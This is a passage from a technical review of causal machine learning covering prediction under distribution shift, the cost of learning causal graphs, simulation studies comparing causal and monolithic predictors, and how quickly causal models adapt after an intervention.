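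Causal knowledge determines how long the list of candidate input sets is. If there are no hidden common causes, someone who knows the graph and which variables shift needs only one invariant set, the stable blanket. Someone who knows neither has to keep all 2ᵈ subsets of the d inputs. In both cases the list also includes the model with all inputs, which may be best if the shift is small.

The difficulty is to tell the candidates apart with so few target samples. What matters is the risk margin Δ, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best candidate on the list. The procedure has three steps:

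1. Split the target samples in half and train an ordinary regression on one half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If none are left, use the regression.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours the more accurate ones.
3. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing or a further round would empty it.

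Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds that of the best linear predictor for the target by at most the smaller of two quantities:

C × d/n_Q and ε + Δ_max + 3r(n_P)

The left-hand quantity is what a regression on the target data alone would achieve, so the procedure never does much worse than ignoring the source data. In the right-hand quantity, ε is the excess error of the best candidate, r(n_P) is the error from having limited source data, and Δ_max is the largest margin among candidates too close to the best to rule out. If ε is small and source data are plentiful, the procedure can rule out any candidate whose margin is well above log(M)/n_Q, where M is the number of candidates that survive the first step.

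Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target samples has a weaker guarantee, of order √(log(M)/n_Q). Ignoring constants, separating eight candidates with a margin of 0.1 would take about 21 samples with their procedure and about 208 with the simple one. The stronger guarantee requires at least on the order of d log d target samples. This number does not rise with the desired accuracy, whereas ordinary regression needs about d/ε samples to bring its excess error down to ε.

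They also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. If n_Q is below some constant divided by Δ, any method that selects one of the two will sometimes select the worse one, even with unlimited source data. Methods that blend or modify the candidates also have an excess error of at least Δ/8, with a probability that does not vanish while n_Q stays on the order of 1/Δ. A list that contains an excellent causal model is therefore of little use without enough target samples to identify it. Whether the log(M) factor is necessary for longer lists remains open.

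#### Why large shifts help

A large shift makes the candidate models easier to tell apart. In linear systems where interventions add a shift of size t to the variables, the error of an invariant model stays fixed, while the error of almost any other model grows like t². The number of samples needed to detect the gap between them therefore falls like 1/t², until it reaches a minimum that larger shifts don't reduce.

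Their worked example has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄. The target is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and each effect is the target plus its own noise. Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. The shift adds t to X₁, X₂ and X₃ but leaves the mechanism of X₄ unchanged. Models trained on unlimited source data have the following errors on the shifted data.

| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
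|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (one cause) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| X₁, X₂ (both causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all four (monolithic) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The monolithic model beats the stable blanket for shifts up to about 1.2 and the two causes alone for shifts up to about 2.4. Knowing only some of the causes is worse than knowing none, because the model with X₁ alone doesn't account for the shift in X₂. This could easily happen in practice. If the training environments differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the inputs common to all sets that pass an invariance test, returns X₁ alone.

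Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with 1,000 source samples and either four or eight target samples, and varied how much causal knowledge went into the list. The knowledge made little difference for small shifts, where the procedure selected the monolithic model with every list, or for large shifts, where even a list of all subsets led to the stable blanket. It helped at medium shifts with four target samples, where longer lists gave larger errors. So a large shift makes it more useful to have an invariant model on the list, but it also makes it possible to find that model with a few labelled samples instead of the graph.

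The graph may not even shorten the list by much. For some linear systems, a list guaranteed to contain the best model for every possible shift must include all 2ᵈ subsets, even when the graph and the shifting variables are known.

#### Tests on real data

The light tunnel is a physical device with a light source, polarising filters and sensors. Experimenters can intervene on its individual parts. Kostin and colleagues used it to predict one sensor reading from other measurements. They trained on three environments with 10,000 samples each and tested on a fourth, where an intervention had strongly shifted the data. Their candidates were the input sets that passed an invariance test across the training environments.

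The model with all inputs had the highest error on the new environment, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. None of the three used target samples. The adaptive procedure had a low error with few target samples, and it began to outperform picking the best candidate as the number of target samples grew.

In a second experiment, the task was to predict the brightness of the light source from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The candidates were 21 linear models on top of CLIP, a pretrained image network. They all used the same inputs but differed in their training environments and objectives. Two objectives designed to be robust to shifts gave almost the same model as ordinary training, and all three had high errors. Picking the best candidate sometimes did worse than training on the target samples alone, and the adaptive procedure avoided this.

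In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the activity of one gene in human cells from that of nine others, after an intervention suppressed a gene that was never suppressed in the training data. No input set passed the invariance test, probably because thousands of unmeasured genes act as common causes. The researchers therefore had to use all 512 subsets as candidates, so any gain came from the target samples, not from causal knowledge. The light tunnel provides stronger evidence for causal methods, but it is a machine built to have a known causal structure.

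### How much data a graph costs

A model that learns its causal graph must use some of its data to search for that graph. If the causal order of N variables is known, each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs either has an arrow or does not, so there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) possible graphs. That gives 8 graphs for three variables, about 3.5 × 10¹³ for ten and about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ for twenty. There are many more if the order is unknown.

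The data needed grow much more slowly than the number of candidate graphs, roughly with its logarithm, and sparse graphs are a small fraction of the total. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao, 2025) gives nearly exact rates for linear systems whose Gaussian noise terms all have the same variance. That assumption makes the order of the variables identifiable from observation alone. In the river chain, rainfall has variance 1, the river level 2 and the gauge 3, so rainfall comes first. Once rainfall is known, the river level has a remaining variance of 1 and the gauge 2, so the river comes next. But this method depends on the units. Recording the river in centimetres and the gauge in metres would give the gauge the smaller variance and wrongly place it before the river.

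Let k be the largest number of parents of any variable, b the size of the weakest coefficient on an arrow, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Up to a constant, the sample sizes that suffice are

- to find the order: (1/b⁴) × (k log(N/k) + log(1/δ))
- to find the parents, given the order: (τ/b²) × (k log(N/k) + log(1/δ))

where τ is one plus the largest sum of squared coefficients on the arrows leaving a single variable. With two parents per variable, going from 10 variables to 20 raises the term k log(N/k) by only 43%. Halving the weakest coefficient multiplies the requirement for the order by 16. Weak arrows are therefore a much bigger problem than numerous variables, especially for working out which way the arrows point. A predictor that only wants few inputs can skip that part, and pay for it later if someone tampers with an effect.

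Other kinds of system show a similar pattern. *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) proves that, for graphs that have no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored, the smallest sufficient sample size is proportional to log(N)/cᵅ. Here c is the strength of the signal, and α depends on how hard it is to test conditional independence in that type of data. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (2026) considers linear systems with non-Gaussian noise in which variables can form feedback loops. Its lower bound has the familiar term for choosing parents, k log(eN/k), plus a term for working out which variables belong to the same loop, s log(eN/s), where s is the size of the largest loop.

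These results concern methods that may have to search a great many sets of parents, and finding the best graph is computationally intractable in general. Many practitioners instead use gradient descent on a score that penalises arrows and forbids loops. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, prove the first finite-sample guarantees for this approach for non-Gaussian data, including yes/no variables and counts. But the guarantees are for the graph with the best score overall, which gradient descent may not find. They also concern recovery of the sparsest graph that fits the distribution, and Deng and colleagues note that the true graph need not be among the sparsest.

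### What a wrong edge does to prediction

Learned graphs usually contain mistakes, and some do far more damage than others. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) measures the damage by counting the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong answer about how intervening on the first affects the second. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the count is zero exactly when the learned graph contains every true arrow. Extra arrows do no harm with unlimited data, but a missing or reversed arrow always makes some answer wrong for some distributions. With N variables, a single wrong arrow can lead to wrong answers for up to 2(N − 1) pairs, which is 38 out of 380 for twenty variables.

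For predicting the river level, the three mistakes look like this:

- **A superfluous arrow**, from an unrelated variable to the river. The model has one more weight to estimate, which costs about 0.01 with 100 samples.
- **A missing arrow**, from rainfall to the river. The model can only predict the average level, so its error is 2 instead of 1. If someone could set rainfall to 10, the error would be 101.
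- **A reversed arrow**, from the gauge to the river. As with the reversed chain earlier, the model is misled when someone sets the gauge.

If a graph contains all the true arrows, an extra arrow cannot make a variable's effect one of its parents, because that would create a loop. A learner should therefore lean towards keeping uncertain arrows, at least when it has enough data to estimate the extra weights. Penalties on the number of arrows favour removing them, and weak arrows are the most likely to be removed. Suppose a parent with variance 1, independent of the other parents, has a coefficient of 0.1. Leaving it out adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, about as much as estimating its weight from 100 samples would add, so the omission would be hard to detect on ordinary test data. If an intervention sets that parent to 10, the omission adds 1.

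## Simulations that vary the data, the number of variables and the density of the graph

In theory, a causal model has two advantages. It restricts its inputs, which helps when data are scarce, and it ignores effects that the intervention disturbs, which helps however much data there are. Simulations can separate these advantages because the researchers know the true graph and decide which models can use it.

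Scherrer and colleagues ran the central experiment of this kind in 2022. Their networks are very small by current standards and their largest systems have 20 variables, so it matters which findings depend on that scale.

### The simulated systems

Each system has 10 or 20 categorical variables. The reported results are for Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every pair of variables is equally likely to be joined by an arrow. By the usual convention, the number in ER-1, ER-2 or ER-3 is the average number of arrows per variable. An ER-1 graph on 20 variables connects about 20 of the 190 pairs, while an ER-3 graph on 10 variables connects about 30 of the 45.

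Each variable's mechanism is a small neural network with random weights that takes the values of the variable's parents and returns a probability for each category. The simulator then draws the variable's value from these probabilities. To intervene, the simulator picks one variable, disconnects it from its parents and draws its value uniformly from the categories. This is a hard intervention with a random value, like assigning treatment by coin flip in a drug trial. Because the categories stay the same, the models never have to extrapolate beyond the training range, although combinations of values that were rare in training may become common.

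Scherrer and colleagues used 10 graphs per setting and 10 random seeds. Their training sets had between 100 and 2,000 samples, half of them observational and half from interventions. The test samples came from interventions that did not occur in training. In each test sample, the models predicted every variable from the others, including the variable set by the intervention.

All the models have the same architecture and the same number of weights. Each has a separate network of 64 hidden units for every variable, and a mask that replaces excluded inputs with zeros. Weights attached to masked inputs have no effect, so the models differ in how many of their weights affect the predictions. In an ER-1 graph with 20 variables, a network that receives only a variable's parents uses on average a twentieth of its first-layer weights, while a monolithic one uses nineteen twentieths.

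### Six models

The models differ in their masks and training. The table gives the average number of inputs per network for systems of 20 variables.

| Model | Inputs for each variable | Inputs in ER-1 | Inputs in ER-3 | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-LL | all other variables | 19 | 19 | observational |
| MAML | all other variables | 19 | 19 | interventional |
| EXP-Causal | true parents | 1 | 3 | observational |
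| EXP-AntiCausal | true children | 1 | 3 | observational |
| EXP-Skeleton | true parents and children | 2 | 6 | observational |
| L-Causal | learned parents | varies | varies | both |

Pseudo-LL (pseudo-log-likelihood) is the plain monolithic predictor, trained to maximise the probability of each variable given all the others. The three EXP ("expert knowledge") models have the same objective but start with a mask taken from the true graph.

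Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains models to adapt quickly. For each training intervention, it takes a gradient step on data from that intervention, measures the error after the step, and changes the starting weights to lower that error. A zero-shot test skips the gradient step, so it measures the error before adaptation, which MAML does not directly minimise.

EXP-Skeleton comes close to using the Markov blanket but leaves out the other parents of a variable's children, which *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) includes in the blanket. Knowing these parents can make the children more informative about the variable. For example, a wet lawn is stronger evidence of rain if we know the sprinkler was off. EXP-Skeleton would use the lawn but not the sprinkler to predict rain, so Pseudo-LL should eventually overtake it when there is plenty of data and no intervention.

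### How L-Causal learns its graph

L-Causal has no graph to start with. It keeps a probability for every possible arrow and alternates between fitting the mechanisms and fitting the graph. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, developed an earlier version of this scheme. Scherrer and colleagues took the graph-fitting step from a later method called ENCO. One round goes as follows:

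1. Draw graphs at random according to the current arrow probabilities. Train the networks on observational data, each time hiding the inputs that the drawn graph leaves out.
2. Freeze the networks and draw a new batch of 100 graphs. Score each graph by how well the networks, using only its arrows, predict the data from the training interventions.
3. Raise the probability of arrows that improved the predictions and lower the probability of those that made them worse. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 updates, then return to step 1.

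The second and third steps minimise

average over interventions and drawn graphs of Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | inputs the graph allows) + λ × (sum of all arrow probabilities)

where the last term is a small charge for every arrow. Training runs for 30 rounds.

The river chain shows why this can find the direction of an arrow. After the first step, the network for the river level can predict from rainfall, the gauge or both, because it was trained with different inputs hidden. On data in which somebody has set the gauge, graphs with an arrow from the gauge to the river predict the river level worse than graphs with only the arrow from rainfall, a difference that observational data alone could not have produced. The probability of the false arrow therefore falls.

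The method needs the random hiding of inputs in the first step. When Ke and colleagues trained the networks with all inputs visible and searched for the graph afterwards, the method failed even on three-variable systems it had previously solved.

### Average accuracy

Scherrer and colleagues present most of their results as curves, so the findings are more about how the models rank than how far apart they are. With little training data, the structured models had a lower average NLL than the monolithic ones. Even EXP-AntiCausal did, although its graph has every arrow reversed. The gap widened when the number of variables rose from 10 to 20 and was larger on sparse graphs than on dense ones. With 1,000 samples, all the models had similar average NLLs.

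This is roughly the pattern we would expect if each extra input adds to what a model must learn. Doubling the number of variables at a fixed density roughly doubles the monolithic predictor's inputs but leaves the average number of parents unchanged. EXP-Causal accordingly kept its accuracy on the larger graphs without additional data. Higher density reduces the structured model's advantage. A parents-only mask hides 18 of the 19 inputs in an ER-1 graph but 16 in an ER-3 graph, so the structured model has more to learn on dense graphs. The monolithic predictor also has more good inputs left on those graphs if one fails.

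L-Causal did worse than EXP-Causal on small training sets because it had not yet learned the correct graph. The number of wrong arrows fell as the data grew, and with enough samples L-Causal matched EXP-Causal. Both then reached the score that the true mechanisms would achieve with no adaptation. L-Causal needed more samples to reach it on dense graphs, which are harder to learn.

It reached that result with at most 2,000 samples, a considerable improvement on its predecessor. For the earlier method, Ke and colleagues recovered chains and tree-like graphs of 13 variables without error, and made seven errors on a graph in which all 13 variables were connected. But without a cap on how many samples the simulator generates per intervention, their typical settings call for about 1.3 billion observational draws and a similar number of interventional ones. Even with the cap, 50,000 interventions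 at 500 to 2,000 samples each require 25 to 100 million samples. Nobody has data on this scale for a real system of a dozen variables.

EXP-Skeleton had the best average at every density. This fits poorly with the claim in Scherrer and colleagues' abstract that causal models outperform the others when data are scarce, because EXP-Skeleton uses effects as well as causes. Its extra inputs help whenever the intervention misses the predicted variable's children. In an ER-1 graph with 20 variables, the average variable has one child, so a random intervention hits a given variable's child about one time in twenty. In the river chain, a monolithic predictor did better on average as long as a moderate fault affected fewer than one case in three. A test with one intervention at a time on a sparse graph is therefore quite favourable to models that use effects.

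### Failures that the average hides

Scherrer and colleagues split the average score by each variable's position in the graph to see where each model fails. They chose ER-1 graphs with 20 variables and 1,000 training samples, a setting in which the models' average scores are close.

| Score | Variables included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NLL-Mean | all | monolithic models and EXP-Skeleton slightly better |
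| NLL-Intervention | the variable set from outside | hard for every model; non-causal ones better |
| NLL-Root | variables without parents | non-causal models better |
| NLL-Remainder | all except roots and the intervened variable | all similar, except that EXP-AntiCausal is clearly worse |
| NLL-Parents | parents of the intervened variable, except roots | causal models hold; the others can fail badly |

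As expected, the causal models predicted roots and intervened variables less accurately than the other models. The important difference was on the parents of the intervened variable, where Pseudo-LL, MAML, EXP-Skeleton and EXP-AntiCausal all did much worse than before, with a large spread between runs, while EXP-Causal and L-Causal did about as well as before. The failures were most severe on sparse graphs, where a variable has few other predictors to offset the one that the intervention made unreliable.

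An average can hide this. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the correct value of each of 20 variables, for an average NLL of 0.69. If an intervention lowers that probability to 0.01 for one variable, the NLL of that variable rises to 4.6, but the average rises only to 0.89. Another model with the same error would still average 0.69 if it gave the correct values of the other 19 variables a probability of 0.61.

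In the sparse graphs, even one such variable per intervention is an overestimate. With 20 variables and 20 arrows on average, between eight and nine variables are roots, and more than half of the arrows start at a root. NLL-Parents leaves out root parents, so an intervention on a random variable affects an average of about 0.4 variables that count towards this score. That is about 2% of the predictions, so even bad failures on them can easily go unnoticed in the mean.

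The same arithmetic means that the breakdown is not quite neutral between the models. NLL-Parents leaves out root parents, which probably makes the problem look rarer than it is, because an intervention on an effect misleads a monolithic predictor about a root parent as much as about any other parent. These failures are counted in NLL-Root, along with many cases in which the effects were intact and useful.

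NLL-Remainder, on the other hand, is biased against EXP-AntiCausal. It leaves out the roots, for which a parents-only model has no inputs, but keeps the variables without children, for which a children-only model has no inputs. Random graphs have, on average, as many variables without children as roots. Some of EXP-AntiCausal's poor result on this score therefore comes from how the score is built. However, EXP-AntiCausal also did worse than EXP-Causal and EXP-Skeleton in every setting on the overall average, which does not have this problem.

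Which score matters depends on what the predictions are for. Someone filling in missing values across a whole database would look at the average and choose EXP-Skeleton. An engineer who wants to know the river level when somebody has tampered with the gauge would look at NLL-Parents.

### Fewer inputs or the right direction

The clearest evidence about why structure helps comes from two pairs of models that each differ in only one respect. In one pair, Pseudo-LL and EXP-Skeleton have the same training objective and observational data, and both use causes and effects, but EXP-Skeleton uses only a variable's immediate neighbours. EXP-Skeleton did clearly better on small samples, and its lead shrank as data accumulated, as expected if the advantage comes from restricting the inputs. So most of the average benefit attributed to structure in the low-data settings does not require the arrows to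 point the right way.

EXP-Skeleton and EXP-Causal also share their data and objective, and differ only in whether they use a variable's children to predict it. Unlike EXP-Causal, EXP-Skeleton failed on the parents of intervened variables. This happened with 1,000 samples, enough that scarce data no longer separated the models' averages, so here the benefit does come from causal direction.

The neighbours in EXP-Skeleton's mask still come from the true graph, and a mask with the same number of randomly chosen inputs would probably have done much worse. EXP-AntiCausal comes closest to such a control. It has exactly as many inputs in total as EXP-Causal, since every arrow has one parent and one child, but its average was weaker throughout. Which inputs a model gets therefore matters as well as how many. It would have been useful to add a model with the full Markov blanket, which restricts the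 inputs without discarding any information.

Ke and colleagues' earlier experiment isolates direction differently, by making data plentiful. They trained a causal model on each of the four kinds of connected graph on three variables, and compared it with a version that always received all the inputs. They then made a soft intervention by randomly redrawing the mechanism of one variable, and indicated to both models which variable had changed. The models had to predict the other two. The table gives their NLL.

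| Graph | All inputs | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.456 | 0.380 |
| Fork | 0.504 | 0.450 |
| Collider | 0.508 | 0.468 |
| All three pairs connected | 0.363 | 0.282 |

The causal model did better on all four graphs. For the chain, it gave the correct value a typical probability of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the other model. The last row, where every pair of variables is connected, is the most informative. That graph has no irrelevant inputs to remove, so the causal mask hides only effects. The gap is nevertheless largest there, and badly estimated weights are very unlikely to explain it, because the simulator supplied almost unlimited data.

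In this test the causal model also won on average, whereas in Scherrer and colleagues' 1,000-sample setting it lost slightly. The scoring explains much of the difference. Ke and colleagues left the intervened variable out of the score, and in a system of three variables an intervention is always close to the variable being predicted. With twenty variables, most predictions concern parts of the system that the intervention did not disturb. The result also covers only four graphs and has no measure of spread. The causal model had trained with inputs randomly hidden, which can improve a network's robustness by itself.

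### Unequal data and other weaknesses of the design

The most serious problem is that the models were trained on different data. Pseudo-LL and the EXP models used only the observational half of the training set, MAML used the interventional half, and L-Causal used both. This does not affect the comparison of Pseudo-LL with EXP-Causal, but it does affect the comparison practitioners care about most, between a plain predictor and a model that learns its own graph. L-Causal beat Pseudo-LL on small samples, but so did MAML, which has no graph, so some of L-Causal's lead may come from training on interventional data.

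L-Causal's training also resembles the test, because its graph-fitting steps remove arrows that make predictions worse under intervention, and NLL-Parents measures that same failure. A monolithic predictor given the same data might learn something similar. Pfister and colleagues proved that in linear models, the weights on an effect shrink towards zero as the training interventions on it get stronger. The experiment lacks a Pseudo-LL model trained on the observational and interventional samples together. Without that control, it shows that L-Causal can learn to avoid anti-causal inputs, but not that it needs a graph to do so.

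To separate the effects of the data and the graph in Scherrer and colleagues' experiment, one would need to vary each independently. *DoTime* (2026), a generator of simulated time series, varies only the data. It compares a model trained on interventions with one of identical capacity trained on observations alone, and the two differed as causal reasoning would predict. Because the models have the same structure, the difference measures what interventional data contribute.

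*DoTime* also found that average error was nearly useless for ranking models. On a scale where 1 is the squared error of always predicting the mean, all the learned models fell between 0.75 and 1.52, and the differences between them were small relative to the noise. The paper's main measures are instead the contrast between twins and whether a model gets the direction of an effect right. Average error was also a poor way to rank models in the random graphs, though for a different reason.

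The monolithic models are built from separate networks, so they are monolithic only in their inputs. This is the right choice for isolating the effect of the mask, but most large models have one network whose layers serve every output. Sharing features between variables in this way might make the weights more efficient to estimate, or it might spread the damage from an intervention further. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) builds a graph into a single network by masking the connections in every hidden layer, so that no path leads from a forbidden input to an output. Comparing one network with and without such masks would be closer to how people now build models.

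L-Causal also trained for longer. The other models trained for 1,000 steps, while L-Causal trained for up to 1,000 steps in each of its 30 rounds, in addition to fitting the graph. Extra steps on a small sample can help or hurt, so it isn't clear whether the longer training favoured L-Causal.

Other limits concern how far the results carry:

- Two sizes of graph show that the gap widened between 10 and 20 variables, but not how it continues.
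- Every variable is measured and no hidden cause affects two of them. With an unmeasured parent, even EXP-Causal could lose its protection.
- Each intervention sets a single variable. Several at once would hit more children, and should favour the causal models on average.
- The true mechanisms and the models are both networks with one hidden layer, so no model suffers from assuming the wrong kind of function.
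- L-Causal represents a single family of discovery methods, as Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge. They regard EXP-Causal as the upper bound for any method that learns the graph.

All the data in Scherrer and colleagues' experiment also come from one kind of generator. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of causal methods often rely on a few hand-made or partly simulated data sets, which makes their conclusions brittle. They propose drawing the causal models, the data and the questions at random from a stated class. Scherrer and colleagues did draw their graphs and mechanisms at random from a fairly narrow class, which is still an improvement on many other experiments.

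### Systems of a thousand variables

Older work tests the same ideas on much larger simulated systems. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes a competition with four prediction tasks. Entrants trained on undisturbed data and made predictions for three test sets, one undisturbed and two in which an outside agent had manipulated some variables.

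One of the tasks, REGED, simulates the activity of 999 genes and has 500 training samples. The target is which of two types of lung cancer a patient has. In the first manipulated test set, the organisers manipulated one direct cause of the target, five of its most predictive direct effects and 94 variables elsewhere in the graph. In the second they manipulated one cause, all 13 direct effects and 86 others.

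In *Causal feature selection for predicting interventions*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège, Van Buggenhout (2016) trained random forests on four sets of inputs from the known graph. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two cancer types, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Inputs | Undisturbed | Five effects manipulated | All effects manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
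| All 999 genes | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Markov blanket | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Blanket without the genes manipulated in the first set | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Parents only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Both advantages are large here. In undisturbed data, using only the Markov blanket instead of all the genes raises the score from 0.82 to 0.98, which is the benefit of fewer inputs. Using only the parents leaves out so much useful information that the score is no better than with all the genes. After the manipulations, the blanket is barely better than guessing, while the parents score the same as before.

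In the third row, someone who knows which genes the first agent manipulated drops them from the inputs and scores 0.93. This is well above the parents' score, as Pfister and colleagues' stable blanket would suggest. The same inputs score only 0.62 against the second agent, who also manipulated the eight remaining effects. The parents are therefore the safe choice for someone who does not know what the agent will do.

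Van Buggenhout found the same pattern in a second network, in which 54 variables, including the target, are causally connected and 946 more are noise. The target has three parents and two children. In undisturbed data, the parents alone predicted the target almost as accurately as the Markov blanket, with average absolute errors of 0.100 and 0.096. The error with all the variables was 0.110. After manipulations of one parent, both children and nine other variables, the error was 0.092 with the parents, 0.733 with all the variables and 0.803 with the blanket. The blanket presumably did worse than all the variables because the model using it relied more heavily on the two children.

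These scores assume that the true graph is already known. In *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, Cawley (2008) tested methods that infer the causes, the effects or the Markov blanket from the training data on all four of the competition's tasks. With a linear predictor, these methods were not significantly more accurate than non-causal feature selection or using every input. Cawley found this somewhat surprising, but the REGED results make it less so. Using the true parents does help, but observational data from a system of this size may not be enough to identify them, and the competition provided no interventional data for training.

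Tillman and Spirtes (2010), in *When causality matters for prediction*, examined why general prediction methods sometimes beat causal ones in such evaluations. This happens partly because some manipulations should not affect a prediction at all, such as any hard intervention that targets neither the predicted variable nor its children. Where a manipulation does matter, they describe a trade-off in which methods that ignore causality make errors because the distribution has changed, while methods that search for causes make errors because of unrepresentative samples, overfitting and wrong assumptions about the form of the equations. Most causal methods of the time were especially prone to this second group of errors.

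L-Causal's weak results on small samples fit this account. But Scherrer and colleagues' design excludes errors from wrong equations and gives L-Causal the interventional data that the competition withheld. Their results therefore probably overstate how well graph learning works on data from an unfamiliar system.

### Models that have practised on many graphs

Newer methods avoid the slow search for a graph by training one model on a very large number of simulated causal systems. The trained model then makes predictions directly from a new data set. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) tests such a model on 500 simulated data sets per setting, including systems with a kind of equation that was not in its training data. The model outperformed every baseline at interventional prediction, even without the graph as input.

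The same experiment isolates fairly well what a graph adds, because the researchers could give the same model the true one. With the graph, the model predicted better under interventions but not in observational data. The researchers explain that causal direction makes no difference to the observational distribution. That is true, but a graph also shortens the list of inputs, which helped a great deal in Scherrer and colleagues' simulations. A model trained on so many systems may already be good at recognising irrelevant inputs. If so, restricting the inputs mainly helps small networks trained from scratch, while knowing the causal direction also helps much stronger models.

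*ACTIVA* (Sauter and Salehkaleybar, 2025) takes a similar approach with a transformer that receives observational data and a proposed intervention, and predicts a full distribution for the outcome. The transformer clearly outperformed a purely correlational baseline on synthetic data and simulated gene activity, and it predicted fewer false effects on variables that the intervention could not influence.

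Training on simulated data does not remove the limits of observational data. Sauter and Salehkaleybar show that, even with an ideal network and infinite samples, the training target is a mixture of the answers from every causal model that fits the observations, weighted by how often the simulator produces each one. When the observations cannot show which of two variables causes the other, the prediction mixes a system in which intervening on one changes the other with a system in which it does not. The weights are only as good as the simulator. The researchers tested ACTIVA outside its training distribution only on the same simulator with changed parameters.

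## Fine-tuning on a few examples after an intervention

Most comparisons so far tested models on shifted data without further training. In practice, someone who notices that a system has changed can often collect a few new examples and train the model on them. A causal model may need fewer examples than a monolithic predictor to recover, even if its first predictions after the change are no better.

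In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed that a model with the correct causal factorisation adapts fastest after an intervention. If the intervention changes only one or a few mechanisms, a model built from the same mechanisms has to relearn only the ones that changed.

### Which factors change

In the main case, a cause A and an effect B each have N possible values. One model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). With plenty of data from a single distribution, the two models fit equally well.

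Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the river is high on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, it rains on 80% of high-river days and 20% of low-river days. Then the climate becomes wetter, and it rains on 90% of days. Only one number in the causal model has to change, the probability of rain. All three numbers in the reverse model change. The probability of a high river goes from 50% to 74%, the probability of rain given a high river from 80% to 97%, and the probability of rain given a low river from 20% to 69%.

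If each variable can take N values, the causal model has N − 1 parameters to relearn and the reverse model has N² − 1. With ten values, that is 9 parameters for the causal model and 99 for the reverse model. If the amount of data needed is proportional to the number of parameters to relearn, the reverse model needs far more data.

Gradient descent updates every factor at once, so the argument also requires unchanged factors to stay roughly where they are. Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient on a factor is zero if training learned it correctly, it uses the true causal parents, and the intervention left its mechanism alone. In the example, a rainy day with a high river pushes the model's score for "high" up in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a rainy day with a low river pushes it down in proportion to 0.8. High water is four times as common on rainy days, so the pushes cancel.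 In general, for a factor with parameters θ,

Σ_b P_θ(b | a) × ∂ log P_θ(b | a)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ_b P_θ(b | a) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. The pushes cancel only on average, though. After three rainy days, an unchanged factor will still have moved somewhat at random.

In the experiment, each variable could take ten values. The researchers drew 100 training distributions at random and 100 new distributions of the cause for each, which gave 10,000 runs. They fine-tuned both models with the same learning rate and measured the log-likelihood on 10,000 test samples after every update. The causal model adapted faster, and the gap was largest over the first 10 to 20 examples. Given enough examples, the two models reached the same log-likelihood.

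### Using adaptation speed to find the direction

If the correct model adapts faster, then the speed of adaptation is evidence about which variable is the cause. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a learning method. It keeps a belief p that A causes B, written as p = sigmoid(γ), and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a new distribution by changing the mechanism of the cause, and take 20 examples from it.
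2. Fine-tune both models on the examples and record L_{A→B} and L_{B→A}, the likelihoods that the two models gave to the examples over the course of fine-tuning.
3. Take one gradient step on γ to reduce −log[p L_{A→B} + (1 − p) L_{B→A}], then return both models to their original parameters.

The gradient in the last step is p − sigmoid(γ + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, so the step moves p towards the probability that Bayes' rule would give after the new examples. For instance, if p is 0.5 and the causal model's log-likelihood is higher by Δ = 2, the step moves p towards 0.88.

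The belief converged on the correct direction within 500 rounds, both for variables with 10 values and for variables with 100. The method also worked for continuous variables, and when small neural networks replaced the probability tables, it recovered the graph in 50 to 100 rounds. But the researchers intervened on the cause in all of these experiments, and they note that the advantage would have been smaller if P(B | A) had changed instead.

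*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) also infers causal direction from training speed, on the grounds that a neural network converges faster when trained in the true causal direction. This claim is about initial training, so we could not use it to infer which model recovers faster from an intervention.

### When the reverse model adapts faster

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that counting parameters is the wrong argument. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters have to change, but on how far they have to move. After T examples, the expected error is at most

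(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where δ is the squared distance between the parameters before fine-tuning and the nearest ideal ones, c sets the step size, and B limits the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models. Both also start with the same error after an intervention, because they encode the same distribution, so the main difference is δ. The formula is only an upper limit, but in their simulations δ correlated well with the error after 100 steps.

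When the intervention is on the cause, Le Priol and colleagues prove that δ is at least K times larger for the reverse model, where K is the number of values per variable. By Bayes' rule,

log P(x | y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x) − log P(y)

so a change in P(x) moves the scores for x by the same amount in each of the reverse model's K conditional distributions. The causal model stores P(x) only once.

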